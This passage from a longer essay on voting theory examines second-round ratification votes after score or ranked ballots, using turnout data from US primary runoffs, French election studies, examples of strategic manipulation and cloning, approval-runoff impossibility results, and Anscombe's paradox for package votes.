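The first two conditions rule out some familiar procedures. For example, holding a vote between two options, then between the winner and a third, and so on, can violate both conditions. When this method and Horan and Sprumont's use the same priorities but choose different options, a majority always prefers the option chosen by Horan and Sprumont's.

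The earlier example with the rankings B-D-C-A, A-B-D-C and C-A-B-D shows the difference. The chairman's sequence elected D, although all three voters preferred B to D. Options that enter the sequence later have higher priority, so D comes first and C second. A and B met in the opening vote, so either could be third. If B is third, the shortlist is D and B, and B wins unanimously. If A is third, B drops out because it loses to A, and D still wins.

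The second result is an example of a general weakness. With four or more options, Horan and Sprumont's procedure sometimes elects an option even though every voter prefers the same other option. Depending on the order of priority, it can elect any member of the Smith set, but never an option outside it. It therefore always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and never elects a Condorcet loser. But strength of feeling doesn't affect the outcome, so in the 51/49 electorate the procedure elects A, with the full loss of 43.9 points.

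A fixed order of priority resolves cycles without another vote. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, instead proposed in 1876 that committees vote again, a procedure Green-Armytage discusses in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* (2023). If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins. Otherwise the committee drops every option outside the Smith set and keeps voting until a Condorcet winner emerges, which can happen only if some members change their votes. For public elections, Green-Armytage suggests letting candidates withdraw and, if the cycle persists, eliminating those with the fewest first choices.

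## Whether the second vote can change anything

A second vote costs time and money, and there is a simple argument that it can't tell a group anything new. The argument has three premises:

1. The same people vote both times.
2. Nobody's preference between the two finalists changes.
3. Both ballots are sincere, so anyone who prefers A to B rates A higher on the first ballot and votes for A on the second.

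If all three premises hold, A receives as many votes in the second round as there are first-stage ballots that rate it above B. Anyone who has those ballots can work out the result in advance. In the 51/49 electorate, where 51 voters rate A at 100 and B at 90, and the other 49 rate A at 0 and B at 100, the ballots already show that A will win.

This redundancy argument is a problem for any design that puts the score winner against the Condorcet winner in a second vote. The Condorcet winner would win every time, so the group could elect it without holding that vote.

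The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the second vote has to show that at least one premise fails by enough to change the winner. If the leading option is ahead by m votes, more than m of its supporters must abstain, or more than half of m must switch sides. In the 51/49 electorate m is 2, so three abstentions or two switches are enough. The argument is much weaker if software predicted the first-stage preferences, because nobody has voted yet.

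### Preferences that the ratings leave out

A sincere rating can still omit a preference. On STAR voting's scale from 0 to 5, for example, 90 out of 100 becomes 4.5, so each of the 51 voters must give B a 4 or a 5. If three of them round up, their ballots rate A and B equally and count for neither side, and B wins the automatic comparison 49 to 48. All 51 still prefer A, which would win a fresh vote.

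The same rounding can also prevent the fresh vote. B now appears to win both counts, and everyone approves it, so Lomax's procedure would end there. Munsterhjelm's 2008 design would still hold a fresh vote between B and the second-placed option, A.

Some voters may deliberately hide a preference. If A's supporters dislike a third option, C, that has a good chance of winning, they may give B the top score as well to keep C out. Lomax thought a pairwise comparison would discourage this, because voters who care about the difference between A and B would have a reason to score them at least one point apart. Scoring B one point lower barely reduces their support for B on a 100-point scale, but on a scale from 0 to 2 it reduces it by half a vote, which he considered probably too much.

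Exaggeration that keeps the options in the same order doesn't affect the argument. A voter who lowers B's score from 90 to 3 still counts as one voter who prefers A. The third premise is therefore fairly safe when the scale is fine-grained and voters know that someone will compare the options in pairs.

### Lomax's reply

Lomax objected mainly to the other two premises. He expected the score winner to usually win the runoff if the ratings were accurate, because lukewarm supporters of the Condorcet winner would stay home or change sides during the campaign. He pointed out that small groups often set aside the majority's first preference for some greater good, and saw no reason large electorates could not do the same.

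On Lomax's account, the second vote tests whether the ratings were accurate. If the 51 voters really lose only 10 points when B wins, many of them may stay at home. If they dislike B and rated it at 90 for tactical reasons, they will come back and vote for A.

Differences in turnout can decide a close vote. If 60% of A's supporters vote and 90% of B's do, B wins by about 44 to 31. More generally, let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let t(A) and t(B) be the turnout among the supporters of each option. B wins when

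t(A) / t(B) < (1 − p) / p.

With a 51–49 split, B wins the second vote if turnout among A's supporters falls below 96% of the turnout among B's. The threshold is 82% for a 55–45 split and two-thirds for 60–40, so a 60–40 electorate would tie if 60% of A's supporters and 90% of B's voted. A majority choice can lower the average rating most when the split is nearly even, so turnout is most likely to reverse the result in the cases that worry utilitarians most.

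For this to work as Lomax hoped, voting must be roughly equally burdensome for both groups. Suppose people vote when the difference between their two ratings, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result, is greater than the burden of voting. The difference is 10 for A's supporters and 100 for B's. If everyone faces the same burden, then over a wide range of burdens all 49 supporters of B vote and all 51 supporters of A stay home. But if voting is ten times as burdensome for B's supporters, perhaps because they work long shifts or live far from a polling place, the two groups are equally likely to vote. If the burden on B's supporters is greater still, A's supporters may be the only ones who vote.

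### What else affects turnout

American primary runoffs provide a good deal of evidence on turnout in second votes. In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate, and ten states hold a runoff if nobody reaches a required share of the vote. *Low Turnout and High Cost in primary runoffs, 1994-2024* (Hutchinson and Fitzgerald, 2024) covers 292 such runoffs for Congress. Turnout fell in 97% of them, with a median drop of 41%. In 2024 it fell in all 16, with a median drop of 63%. FairVote, which published the study, campaigns to replace runoffs with ranked ballots, but the turnout figures come from official results.

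Hutchinson and Fitzgerald also report that runoff voters tend to be older, whiter and wealthier than first-round voters. In 2024 the median drop in turnout was 70% among voters of colour and 64% among white voters, which they suggest may reflect obstacles to voting. Older and wealthier people do not have more at stake in every contest, so a runoff that gives them extra weight is a poor measure of how much people care.

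A study of Georgia's 2008 Democratic Senate runoff, *Runoff Voters Will Do the Darndest Things*, found low turnout among Black voters. It concluded that even a Black candidate has trouble persuading them to return for a second round.

The median drop in turnout was also larger when the runoff took place more than 30 days after the primary, at 48% compared with 33% for earlier runoffs. This is a correlation, and the states with long gaps may differ in other ways. Still, a few extra weeks seem more likely to make people forget a vote, or find it inconvenient, than to weaken their preferences that much.

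Turnout for one contest can even depend on what else is on the ballot. FairVote's *Georgia runoff elections see turnout decline as much as 65%* covers the runoffs that Georgia held on 16 June 2026. Both parties had to choose candidates for lieutenant governor and secretary of state:

| Runoff | Fall in Republican turnout | Fall in Democratic turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant governor | 22.2% | 62.8% |
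| Secretary of state | 21.7% | 62.7% |

Republicans, unlike Democrats, also had closely watched runoffs for governor and the US Senate that day. Those contests probably drew many Republicans to the polls, where they then voted in the races for lesser offices. Scheduling a ratification vote alongside another contest may help one side in the same way.

Some people who abstain care about the election, but their favourite is no longer in it. Pons and Tricaud (2017), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, studied French elections in which a third candidate enters the second round if at least 12.5% of registered citizens voted for them in the first. They compared races in which the third candidate fell just above or just below this threshold. Third candidates who entered drew votes partly from people who would otherwise have chosen one of the top two, and partly from "loyal" voters who would otherwise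 have abstained. A loyal voter who abstains may be indifferent between the other two candidates, or may prefer one but refuse to vote for either, and the abstention looks the same in both cases.

The turnout figures in Lomax's example could easily be reversed. If 90% of A's supporters vote and 60% of B's do, A wins by about 46 to 29. An observer who took turnout as a sign of strong feeling would conclude that A's supporters care more, although each has only a tenth as much at stake as each of B's supporters.

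Turnout need not fall much in the second vote. In the French local and parliamentary races discussed below, it averaged 63.6% in the first round and 62.8% in the second, a week later. Holding the second vote soon and making voting easy should reduce the influence of age and income, but it also brings back the people with weak preferences whom Lomax expected to stay at home. The better a group is at getting everyone to vote again, the closer it comes to meeting the first premise of the redundancy argument.

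### When the first-round leader loses

If runoffs merely repeated the first count, the leader would always win. In practice, leaders often lose, though the rate varies widely:

- In the congressional primaries that Hutchinson and Fitzgerald examined, someone other than the first-round leader won 33% of runoffs over the past two decades, and half of those in 2024.
- In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted 68 primary runoffs for federal and statewide offices from 2000 to 2014. The leader lost eight.
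- In Texas, Smart Politics' *Paxton received the largest support in a Texas U.S. Senate runoff* lists 18 Senate primary runoffs since 1906. The second-placed candidate won ten.

The size of the lead explains some of the variation. According to The Texas Tribune, Texas candidates who led by at least 15 points won their runoff 90% of the time. Those who led by less than 10 points, with under 40% of the vote, won 45% of the time.

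Most of these reversals are consistent with the redundancy argument. Voters in a primary mark only one name, so the first count doesn't show which finalist the eliminated candidates' supporters prefer. Those supporters can put the runner-up ahead in the second vote even if the same people vote and nobody changes their mind. A ranked ballot in the primary might have predicted the result exactly.

A reversal may also fail to help a minority that feels strongly. Glaser (2006), citing the civil rights lawyer Frank Parker, describes the 1967 Democratic primaries for the Mississippi legislature. Eight Black candidates led in the first round, and all eight lost the runoff to a white opponent. Another twelve came second and also lost. The most likely explanation is that white voters divided their support among several candidates in the first round and united behind the remaining one in the second.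 If so, the first count had hidden a majority, which then defeated the minority's candidates in the runoff.

One recent runoff does show that at least one of the three premises failed. In 2026 Senator John Cornyn narrowly led the Republican Senate primary in Texas, but lost the runoff to the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. FairVote's *Texas Senate runoff sees turnout decline by 36%* gives these figures, which are provisional for the runoff:

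| Candidate | Primary, 3 March | Runoff, 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| John Cornyn | 907,239 | 501,725 |
| Ken Paxton | 881,141 | 885,949 |
| All others | 377,433 | – |
| Total | 2,165,813 | 1,387,674 |

Paxton won 63.8% of the runoff vote. If the same people had voted in March and in the runoff, and none had changed their minds, he would have received at most 1,258,574 votes, or 58.1%, even with the support of everyone who had backed an eliminated candidate. So some people must have skipped the runoff, voted only in the runoff, changed sides, or voted insincerely in March.

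This doesn't show that the winner changed. With full turnout and unchanged preferences, Paxton would have needed the support of only about 53.5% of those who had voted for eliminated candidates. The totals also don't show why Cornyn lost about 405,000 votes, since his supporters may have stayed home or switched to Paxton during the twelve-week campaign. Without ratings of the two men, we can't tell whether Paxton's supporters had more at stake.

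### How the first result influences the second

Voters in a runoff usually know who came first, and this knowledge can affect their choice. Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud (2021), in *The Large Effects of a Small Win*, measured the effect in 22,557 French races from 1958 to 2017.

Comparing all first-placed candidates with all runners-up would be misleading, because the leaders were more popular to begin with. The study therefore uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. For each candidate, let X be the lead over the other member of the top two, which is negative for the runner-up. Let T be 1 for the first-placed candidate and 0 for the runner-up. If Y is the outcome of interest, such as winning the second round, the model is

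Y = α + τT + β₁X + β₂XT + error.

As X approaches zero, the two candidates have almost the same number of votes, and τ is the remaining difference between them. Luck largely decides which of two nearly tied candidates comes first, so they should be alike in other respects. The researchers found no systematic difference in gender, party, political orientation, electoral history or the other characteristics they checked.

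Coming first in the first round raised a candidate's chance of winning the second by 5.8 percentage points, from 45.8% for candidates who narrowly came second. Part of this effect came from coordination. Up to three or four candidates can qualify for the second round in France, and allied parties sometimes agree that their lower-placed candidate should withdraw.

A ratification vote is more like the races in which only two candidates qualified, where the effect was 5.9 points. Some runners-up still withdrew, mostly in favour of a candidate from the same side of politics. Those who stayed may have been stronger than those who left, so the data give only a range for the effect on voters. Among candidates who stayed in the race, coming first added 1.0 to 1.9 points to vote share and 4.9 to 5.9 points to the chance of winning.

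When the two finalists had the same political orientation, coming first added between 7.5 and 18.6 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. When their orientations differed, the estimated effect was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues also compared results within districts, using 475,501 polling precincts and municipalities. The effect was larger where more people had voted for one of the top two in the first round, and smaller where more had abstained. This suggests that the effect came mainly from active voters who hesitated between the two leaders, rather than from people who had abstained.

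The researchers think that most of these voters wanted to be on the winning side, a tendency known as the bandwagon effect. Voters may instead treat first place as evidence of quality, but nearly tied candidates have received almost the same support, and coming first helped incumbents, whom voters already knew, about as much as it helped other candidates. Both explanations are a problem for the redundancy argument, because voters who take first place as evidence have changed their preference, and those who want to back a winner may vote for the option they like less.

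The finding doesn't seem to be limited to France. In 4,075 parliamentary races in 19 other countries, coming first raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2023), the published version of the study, also finds that first-placed candidates are more likely to win.

The Texas Tribune reports that runners-up in Texas who finished within 2.5 points of the leader won 62% of their runoffs. This count does not rule out an advantage from coming first, because it does not separate the effect of rank from other differences between the candidates. If narrow leaders in Texas are often incumbents whom most primary voters wanted to replace, they may lose despite such an advantage.

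In a ratification vote, the bandwagon effect can break the deadlock between two counts, but it favours whichever option people see as the leader, whether or not its supporters have more at stake. In the 51/49 electorate, B leads by 9,490 points to 5,100, while A leads the pairwise count by 51 voters to 49. Publishing only the points would make B look like the clear favourite, and publishing only the pairwise count would put A first. Publishing both is fairer, although voters may pay more attention to the larger gap. The group could instead withhold the results until after the second vote, but A's supporters would not find out how much the other side stands to lose before voting again.

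### What a fresh vote can show

A second vote lets people respond to the first result. The 51 supporters of A may have rated B at 90 without knowing that the other 49 would rate A at 0. Once they know, some may decide that gaining 10 points each doesn't justify the other side losing 100 each. An automatic comparison of the first ballots can't include that decision, because voters make it only after seeing the result.

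Whether people give way like this is uncertain. The French and American studies don't test it, since election results don't record how much each voter had at stake. An experiment could collect ratings from several groups, show the ratings to half of the groups, and then ask every group to vote again with the same effort required of everyone. If more members of the majority changed sides in the groups that saw the ratings, this would support Lomax. The experimenters would also need to show some groups the ranking without the ratings, to separate generosity from a wish to back the winner.

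Even a real vote can be hard to interpret from its totals. Suppose the first ballots favour A by 51 to 49 and B wins the second vote by 44 to 31. Perhaps 20 supporters of A and five supporters of B stayed at home, as in Lomax's example. But the totals would be the same if ten supporters of A changed sides, ten more stayed at home, and 15 supporters of B stayed at home. Then A's original supporters would have turned out at a higher rate than B's, 80% against 69%, and B would have won because people changed their minds. A committee that votes openly can tell these cases apart. In a secret ballot, an anonymous code linking each person's two votes would also distinguish them, at some risk to privacy.

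A fresh vote may also make an unexpected winner easier to accept. Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come-from-behind victories under ranked-choice voting and runoff*, asked American voters about elections in which the first-round leader eventually lost. Such victories significantly reduced satisfaction when they came from recounting ranked ballots. The effect was weaker when they came from a runoff, where voters had a chance to vote on the reversal. Override produces such reversals by design, so a group that expects its first-stage winner to lose fairly often has some reason to hold the second vote even when it is confident of the result.

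## How the first stage can be manipulated

In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting insincerely. But the first round decides which two options reach that vote. A voter can therefore misstate their opinions in the first round to get a pair of options that suits them better, and then vote honestly in the second.

Two tactics matter most here. A voter can bury a rival by rating or ranking it below their true opinion of it, so that it does worse against their favourite. A voter can also promote a weak opponent, which voting theorists also call pushover, by giving an option extra support because their favourite would beat it in the final.

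### A worked example

One hundred voters rate three options from 0 to 10. Their sincere ratings are:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 24 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 580 | 620 | 300 |

B has the highest total and is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 54 to 46 and C by 70 to 30. A would lose an honest final to B but beat C by 70 to 30, so A's 46 supporters want C to replace B in the final. They change their scores to 10 for A, 9 for C and 0 for B. C's total rises to 714, A's stays at 580 and B's drops to 390. The ballots now form a majority cycle in which A beats C, C beats B by 76 to 24, and B beats A.

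Suppose the group always holds a runoff and uses the totals when there is no Condorcet winner, as Munsterhjelm's 2008 design allows. The finalists are then C and A. Everyone votes honestly in the runoff and A wins 70 to 30, so the 46 get an option they rated 10 instead of one they rated 5. STAR voting would also elect A, because the 46 still rate A one point above C.

The 46 risk C winning the final. If their ratings measure how much they benefit, they gain on average as long as A has a better than even chance of beating C. If no one changes sides, C can win only if turnout among voters who prefer A falls below 43% of the turnout among C's supporters.

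Under Lomax's conditional trigger, by contrast, C wins without a second vote, and the 46 get the option they like least. No second vote is held because C has the highest total and belongs to the Smith set, and 76 voters rate it at or above the midpoint.

This looks like a good deterrent, but a milder lie avoids the danger. Suppose the 46 still rate A at 10 and B at 0, and change only their rating of C:

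| Their rating of C | C's total | Runoff always held | Lomax's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | B beats A, 54–46 | A wins outright |
| 2 to 6 | 392 to 576 | A beats C, 70–30 | A wins outright |
| 7 to 9 | 622 to 714 | A beats C, 70–30 | C wins outright |

When the 46 voters rate C at 6 or less, A has the highest total. Their false ballots create a cycle, so B is no longer the Condorcet winner, and Lomax's rule makes A its own challenger. Since 70 voters approve A, there is no second vote. Any rating of C from 2 to 6 succeeds under both designs. Lomax's trigger works only against manipulators who lower C's rating too far, and they could use a rough poll to estimate the limit.

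The 54 voters who prefer B to A can defend themselves if the group always holds a runoff. If the 24 lower A to 0 and the 30 raise B to 10, B has 540 points and A has 460, however the other 46 voters score C. A can then reach the runoff only against B, and B wins. This works only if both groups exaggerate their scores.

### What a fresh vote can and cannot repair

If the 54 defend B in this way and the 46 rate C at 9, the finalists are C and B. In a fresh vote, the 46 can vote for B, which they actually prefer to C, and B wins by 70 to 30. An automatic comparison would use their first ballots, on which they rate C above B. The 30 rate both at 10 and count for neither, so C wins by 46 to 24. After a failed manipulation, an automatic comparison can therefore leave the manipulators with a result they like less, which a fresh vote would let them avoid.

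In *Instant Score-off*, an online discussion of what later became STAR, Shentrup (2014) used a similar argument in favour of automatic comparisons. He imagined Green supporters who rate the Democrat above the Green because they expect the Democrat to do better against the Republican. If the Green and the Democrat both reach the final, those ballots help to defeat the voters' favourite.

Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, replied that voters will always be honest in a genuine second round, and that this can correct exaggeration in the first. He is right about the choice between the finalists. But in the example above, if the 46 succeed, B does not reach the second ballot, so honest voting in the final cannot elect it.

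Such tactics would matter less if the first-stage rule were hard to manipulate. Score voting seems a poor choice in this respect. Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* compares eight voting rules using computer simulations and finds score and approval voting among the most vulnerable to strategic voting. The Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, was the least vulnerable.

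### When extra support backfires

Under some procedures, people can get a worse result by voting sincerely. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) defines a rule as monotone if moving a winning candidate up on some ballots, without reordering the other candidates, never makes that candidate lose. In a no-show paradox, a group of voters would have got a result they liked better by not voting.

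An ordinary top-two runoff can fail in both ways. Take these 100 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | A | B |

A and B reach the final, and A wins by 65 to 35. Suppose that ten of B's 35 voters change their minds and rank the options A-B-C. A then has 49 first choices, C has 26 and B has 25, so A faces C in the final and loses by 51 to 49. Gaining ten supporters made A lose, because their switch took B out of the final.

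If the same ten voters keep their original ranking but stay at home, C again replaces B in the final and beats A by 51 to 39. These voters prefer C to A, so they do better by not voting.

A score-based first stage avoids the monotonicity problem if it sends the two highest totals to the final. If A is already a finalist, raising A's rating keeps A in the final against the same opponent, and A does at least as well there as before. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for approval ballots, and the same reasoning applies to ratings. Smith was therefore mistaken, on this definition, to list nonmonotonicity among the faults of score voting with a top-two runoff.

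He also listed the no-show paradox, and there he was right. Suppose the sincere ratings are:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 24 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 520 | 270 | 300 |

A meets C in the final and wins 64 to 30. Six more voters then join and rate A 10, B 9 and C 0. Their scores raise B's total to 324, so B replaces C in the final and beats A 54 to 46. If the six had rated B at 4 instead, C would have stayed in second place and A would have won. Voters who understand this have a reason to give a low score to an option they like almost as much as their favourite.

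### Running near-identical candidates

Changing the list of candidates can also change the finalists. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone makes no significant difference to the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition in 1987 and showed that instant runoff voting (the Hare rule) satisfies it. Most well-known ranking-based rules do not satisfy it.

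When voters mark only one name, a candidate's clones split that candidate's supporters. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) identifies two ways to exploit this in a top-two runoff. A manipulator can clone their favourite so that both finalists are copies of it, or clone other candidates so that the favourite faces an opponent it can beat. Suppose the favourite has 46 first choices and three rivals have 18 each. If the favourite's supporters split evenly between two copies, each copy gets 23 votes and both reach the final.

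With rating and approval ballots, a faction doesn't have to divide its supporters between two similar candidates, because each voter can fully support both. This makes it much easier to take both places in the final, as B and its near copy did under STAR voting in the 51/49 electorate. Any faction that expects to come first therefore has a reason to nominate a second, similar candidate. A committee that controls the list of options can likewise add a similar option, in addition to its power to decide what to propose at all.

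Eliminating one option at a time gives better protection. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) studies Approval-IRV, a version of instant runoff voting that lets voters rank options equally. In each round, every ballot counts in full for each of its highest-ranked remaining options, and the rule eliminates the option with the least support. Adding a clone doesn't change any other option's support in any round, so the rule is independent of clones. But it is not monotone. In the example with 39, 35 and 26 voters, nobody ranks two options equally, so Approval-IRV gives the same results as the top-two runoff.

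### A conflict between three requirements

Delemazure and colleagues looked for a way to choose two finalists that avoids these problems. In the procedures they studied, voters approve as many options as they like, a rule uses these approvals to choose two finalists, and a majority vote decides between them. They assumed that the same people vote in both rounds and that they vote sincerely each time.

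Their example has 17 voters. Two approve only A, six approve A and B, four approve A, B and C, four approve C and D, and one approves only D. Three reasonable rules produce three different finals:

- Sending the two options with the most approvals gives A against B.
- Choosing the pair for which the most voters approve at least one finalist gives A against D, because everyone approves one of the two.
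- Giving each pair one point for a voter who approves one finalist and one and a half points for a voter who approves both gives A against C.

In the rankings that Delemazure and colleagues attach to these ballots, B is the Condorcet winner and beats A by 12 to 5. But B reaches the final only if the group sends the two most approved options. Everyone who approves B also approves A, so a rule designed to select varied finalists leaves B out. Protecting against clones can therefore exclude the Condorcet winner from the final.

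Delemazure and colleagues then prove that no procedure of this kind can be monotone, neutral between options (like majority rule in May's theorem), and weakly clone-proof at the same time. A procedure is clone-proof if adding a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or how the other options fare. "Weakly" means that this requirement doesn't apply when one option appears on every ballot that approves anything.

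The proof starts with 13 voters. One approves only A, one approves only B, one approves only C, and the other ten approve all three. The ten don't affect who reaches the final, but there are enough of them to decide who wins it.

1. The approvals are the same for all three options, so a neutral rule must allow A and B as a possible pair of finalists. Suppose the ten rank C first, A second and B third. A would beat B, so A is a possible winner.
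2. The voter who approved only B now approves A as well and moves it above C. By monotonicity, A must still be a possible winner. A would lose to C, so it can win only against B, and A and B must still be possible finalists.
3. The finalists depend only on the approvals, so this remains true if the ten change their minds and rank B above A. Now B is a possible winner. Suppose the voter who approved only A approves B as well. By monotonicity, B must still be able to win. It would lose to C, so A and B must still be possible finalists.
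4. Two voters now approve A and B, one approves C, ten approve everything, and every voter ranks A and B next to each other. A and B are therefore clones. If B had never stood, C would have beaten A by 11 to 2. A weakly clone-proof rule must therefore elect C, but C cannot win a final between A and B.

Any two of the requirements are compatible:

| Requirements met | Finalists | Requirement not met |
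|---|---|---|
| Neutral and monotone | The two most approved options | Weakly clone-proof |
| Neutral and weakly clone-proof | The pair for which most voters approve at least one | Monotone |
| Monotone and weakly clone-proof | The same two named options every time | Neutral |

The first ballots make no difference to the procedure in the last row, so in practice a group has to choose between the first two. If factions can easily add similar candidates, protection against clones matters more. If an independent body fixes the list of options, advancing the two most approved options is simpler and never penalises an option for gaining support.

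The conflict also affects score ballots when a procedure always holds a final and chooses the finalists from the ratings alone. Voters may use only the top and bottom of the scale, which turns their score ballots into approval ballots. Lomax's procedure falls outside the theorem because it sometimes declares a winner without a final.

Delemazure and colleagues call a procedure weakly strategy-proof if a voter who approves none of the possible winners can never make an option they approve a possible winner by voting differently. A second theorem shows that no approval runoff can have this property and also reject every option that is clearly inferior to another. An option is clearly inferior if every voter ranks the other higher and at least one voter approves the other but not it. Of the rules they examined, the only strategy-proof one allows every pair of options into the final, so it ignores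 the first ballots.

### Would voters promote a weak opponent?

These results show that manipulation is possible, but voters may not find it worthwhile when others also vote strategically. *Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) analyses this for ordinary top-two runoffs with three candidates and many voters, assuming that either finalist has some chance of winning the second round.

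An equilibrium is a situation in which no voter could do better by voting differently. In this model, no one promotes a weak opponent in any equilibrium that survives small errors in voters' expectations, such as those caused by an inaccurate poll.

A single vote matters only if the result is almost tied at some point. In a very large electorate, one kind of near-tie is usually far more likely than any other, and strategic voters act as if it were the only one. Let R be the front-runner, S the opponent more likely to beat R in a final, and W the weaker opponent. If the most likely near-tie is R falling just short of half the votes, R's supporters should vote for R. If it is between S and W for second place, a vote for R achieves nothing, so all strategic voters choose S or W, and R can't be the front-runner after all.

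R's supporters would divide their votes between R and W only if the two near-ties were equally likely. In one example, this requires R to have 47.549% of the vote, W 28% and S 24.451%. Any drop in S's share would lead many of R's supporters to vote for R again.

The Condorcet winner can still lose. Bouton and Gratton give this example:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
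| 16% | R | S | W |
| 9% | R | W | S |
| 20% | S | R | W |
| 15% | S | W | R |
| 10% | W | R | S |
| 30% | W | S | R |

S would beat R by 65 to 35 and W by 51 to 49. But voters expect R and W to lead, so everyone who prefers R to W votes for R, including the 20% whose favourite is S. R gets 45%. A few of W's supporters, 4% of the electorate, switch to S because it has a better chance of defeating R. W gets 36%, S comes last with 19%, and W is likely to win the second round.

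Something similar may have happened in France in 2007. Most polls suggested that the centrist François Bayrou would have defeated any opponent in the second round of the presidential election, but he came third in the first.

Coordination could prevent such an outcome. Bouton and Gratton cite a study by Messner and Polborn of equilibria that no group of voters can profitably upset by acting together. If there is a Condorcet winner, only it can win in such an equilibrium. Similarly, the defence of B in the worked example succeeds only if two groups act together.

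Promoting a weak opponent can become worthwhile again if most people vote sincerely, as 89% do in another of Bouton and Gratton's examples. If everyone were sincere, R would get 41% of the vote, S 30% and W 29%, and S would beat R in the second stage. The 11% who vote strategically are enough to lift W above S, and R then beats W by 55.5% to 44.5%.

This works only if R's sincere supporters alone give R more than a third of the vote. One estimate cited by Bouton and Gratton puts the strategic share of the electorate between 63.4% and 84.9%. Even at the lower figure, at least 91.1% of voters would have to like R best. Under a lower set of estimates, 50.7% would still have to, and a candidate with that much support would win without the tactic. The tactic becomes plausible only if about a tenth of voters are strategic, in which case 37% is enough. A survey on the 2007 French parliamentary elections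 found nobody who planned to use it.

### What carries over to score ballots

Some of Bouton and Gratton's assumptions fit a ratification vote based on scores. Voters in a large group still have to consider which near-tie is most likely, and the outcome of a fresh second vote remains uncertain.

Two other assumptions do not carry over to score ballots. With a single mark, a voter can help W only by abandoning R. On a score ballot, the 46 supporters of A gave C up to 9 points while still giving A the full 10. A's total stayed at 580, so promoting C didn't weaken A. The argument that the front-runner's supporters would all desert therefore fails.

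The other assumption is that a candidate can win outright with more than half the votes. This gives R's supporters a reason to vote for R, because their votes might spare R a second round. Munsterhjelm's 2008 design always has a second round, so it doesn't give them this reason. Lomax's procedure lets some options win outright, but a voter can help A over that threshold and promote C on the same ballot.

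Bouton and Gratton's result therefore gives no reason to think that a score-based first stage is safe. Naming the Condorcet winner as challenger also offers limited protection, because the organisers can identify that winner only from the first ballots. In the worked example, B was the true Condorcet winner, but false ratings from 46 voters hid this.

It is not yet known whether people would do this. Laboratory elections with score ballots and a real second vote could help to find out. The risk is probably greatest in small groups. Bouton and Gratton accept that committee members may know one another's views well enough to promote a weak opponent successfully, even with single-mark ballots.

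## Putting a whole package to an up-or-down vote

Many groups decide several yes/no issues and then vote on the answers as a single package, as when a party settles its platform point by point before members vote on the whole. The obvious way to build the package is to take the majority's side on each issue, which gives the issue-wise majority. This package can lose the final vote even though each part has majority support.

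### Five voters and three issues

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, illustrate it with five voters and three equally important issues:

| Voter | Opinions | Parts of (+,+,+) they agree with | Parts of (+,+,−) they agree with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+,−,−) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (−,+,−) | 1 | 2 |
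| 3 | (−,−,+) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (+,+,+) | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | (+,+,+) | 3 | 2 |

On each issue, three of the five voters want +, so the issue-wise majority is (+,+,+). Suppose voters support a package when they agree with more than half of it. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with only one part, so the package fails by 3 to 2. The opposite package, (−,−,−), would pass by 3 to 2, although it matches the minority view on every issue. This happens because voters 4 and 5 are in the majority on every issue, while voters 1, 2 and 3 are each in the majority on only one.

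The package would pass if the outcome on any one issue were changed. (+,+,−) passes by 4 to 1, with only voter 3, who loses on every issue, voting against it. (+,−,+) and (−,+,+) also pass by 4 to 1, but voter 2 loses on every issue under the first and voter 1 under the second. The ballots give no reason to prefer one of these three packages to another, so whoever chooses the package also chooses which voter loses.

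A repaired package is also open to amendment. If someone moves to change (+,+,−) back to (+,+,+), the motion concerns only the third issue and passes by 3 to 2, leaving the group with a package that fails the final vote. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) show in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that if a package takes the minority's side on any issue, a majority prefers the same package with that issue reversed. Only an issue-wise majority can therefore be a Condorcet winner among packages. A group that repairs a package has to close it to amendments before the final vote.

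Baharav and colleagues also point out that agreeing with more than half of a package is the same as preferring it to its exact opposite. Real voters are more likely to compare it with the status quo. If − means "no change" on every issue, (+,+,+) still loses by 3 to 2, because its opposite is the status quo. But (+,+,−) now beats (−,−,−) by only 2 to 1, because voters 1 and 2 each gain on one issue and lose on another, so they have no preference.

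### When the paradox cannot occur

In 1983 Carl Wagner proved his "rule of three-fourths". If the majorities on the separate issues average at least 75%, the package of majority positions does not lose an up-or-down vote.

The proof works by counting disagreements in two ways. With n voters and t issues there are nt opinions, and if the majorities average at least 75%, at most nt/4 of these opinions disagree with the package. Everyone who opposes the package disagrees with it on more than half of the t issues. If more than half of the n voters opposed it, there would be more than nt/4 disagreements, which is a contradiction.

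The threshold can't be much lower. Suppose 51 of 101 voters each disagree with the majority on 51 of 101 issues, with the disagreements spread evenly across the issues, and the other 50 voters agree with the majority on everything. The package then loses 51 to 50, even though the majorities on the individual issues average 74.5%. In the five-voter example, the majorities average 60%.

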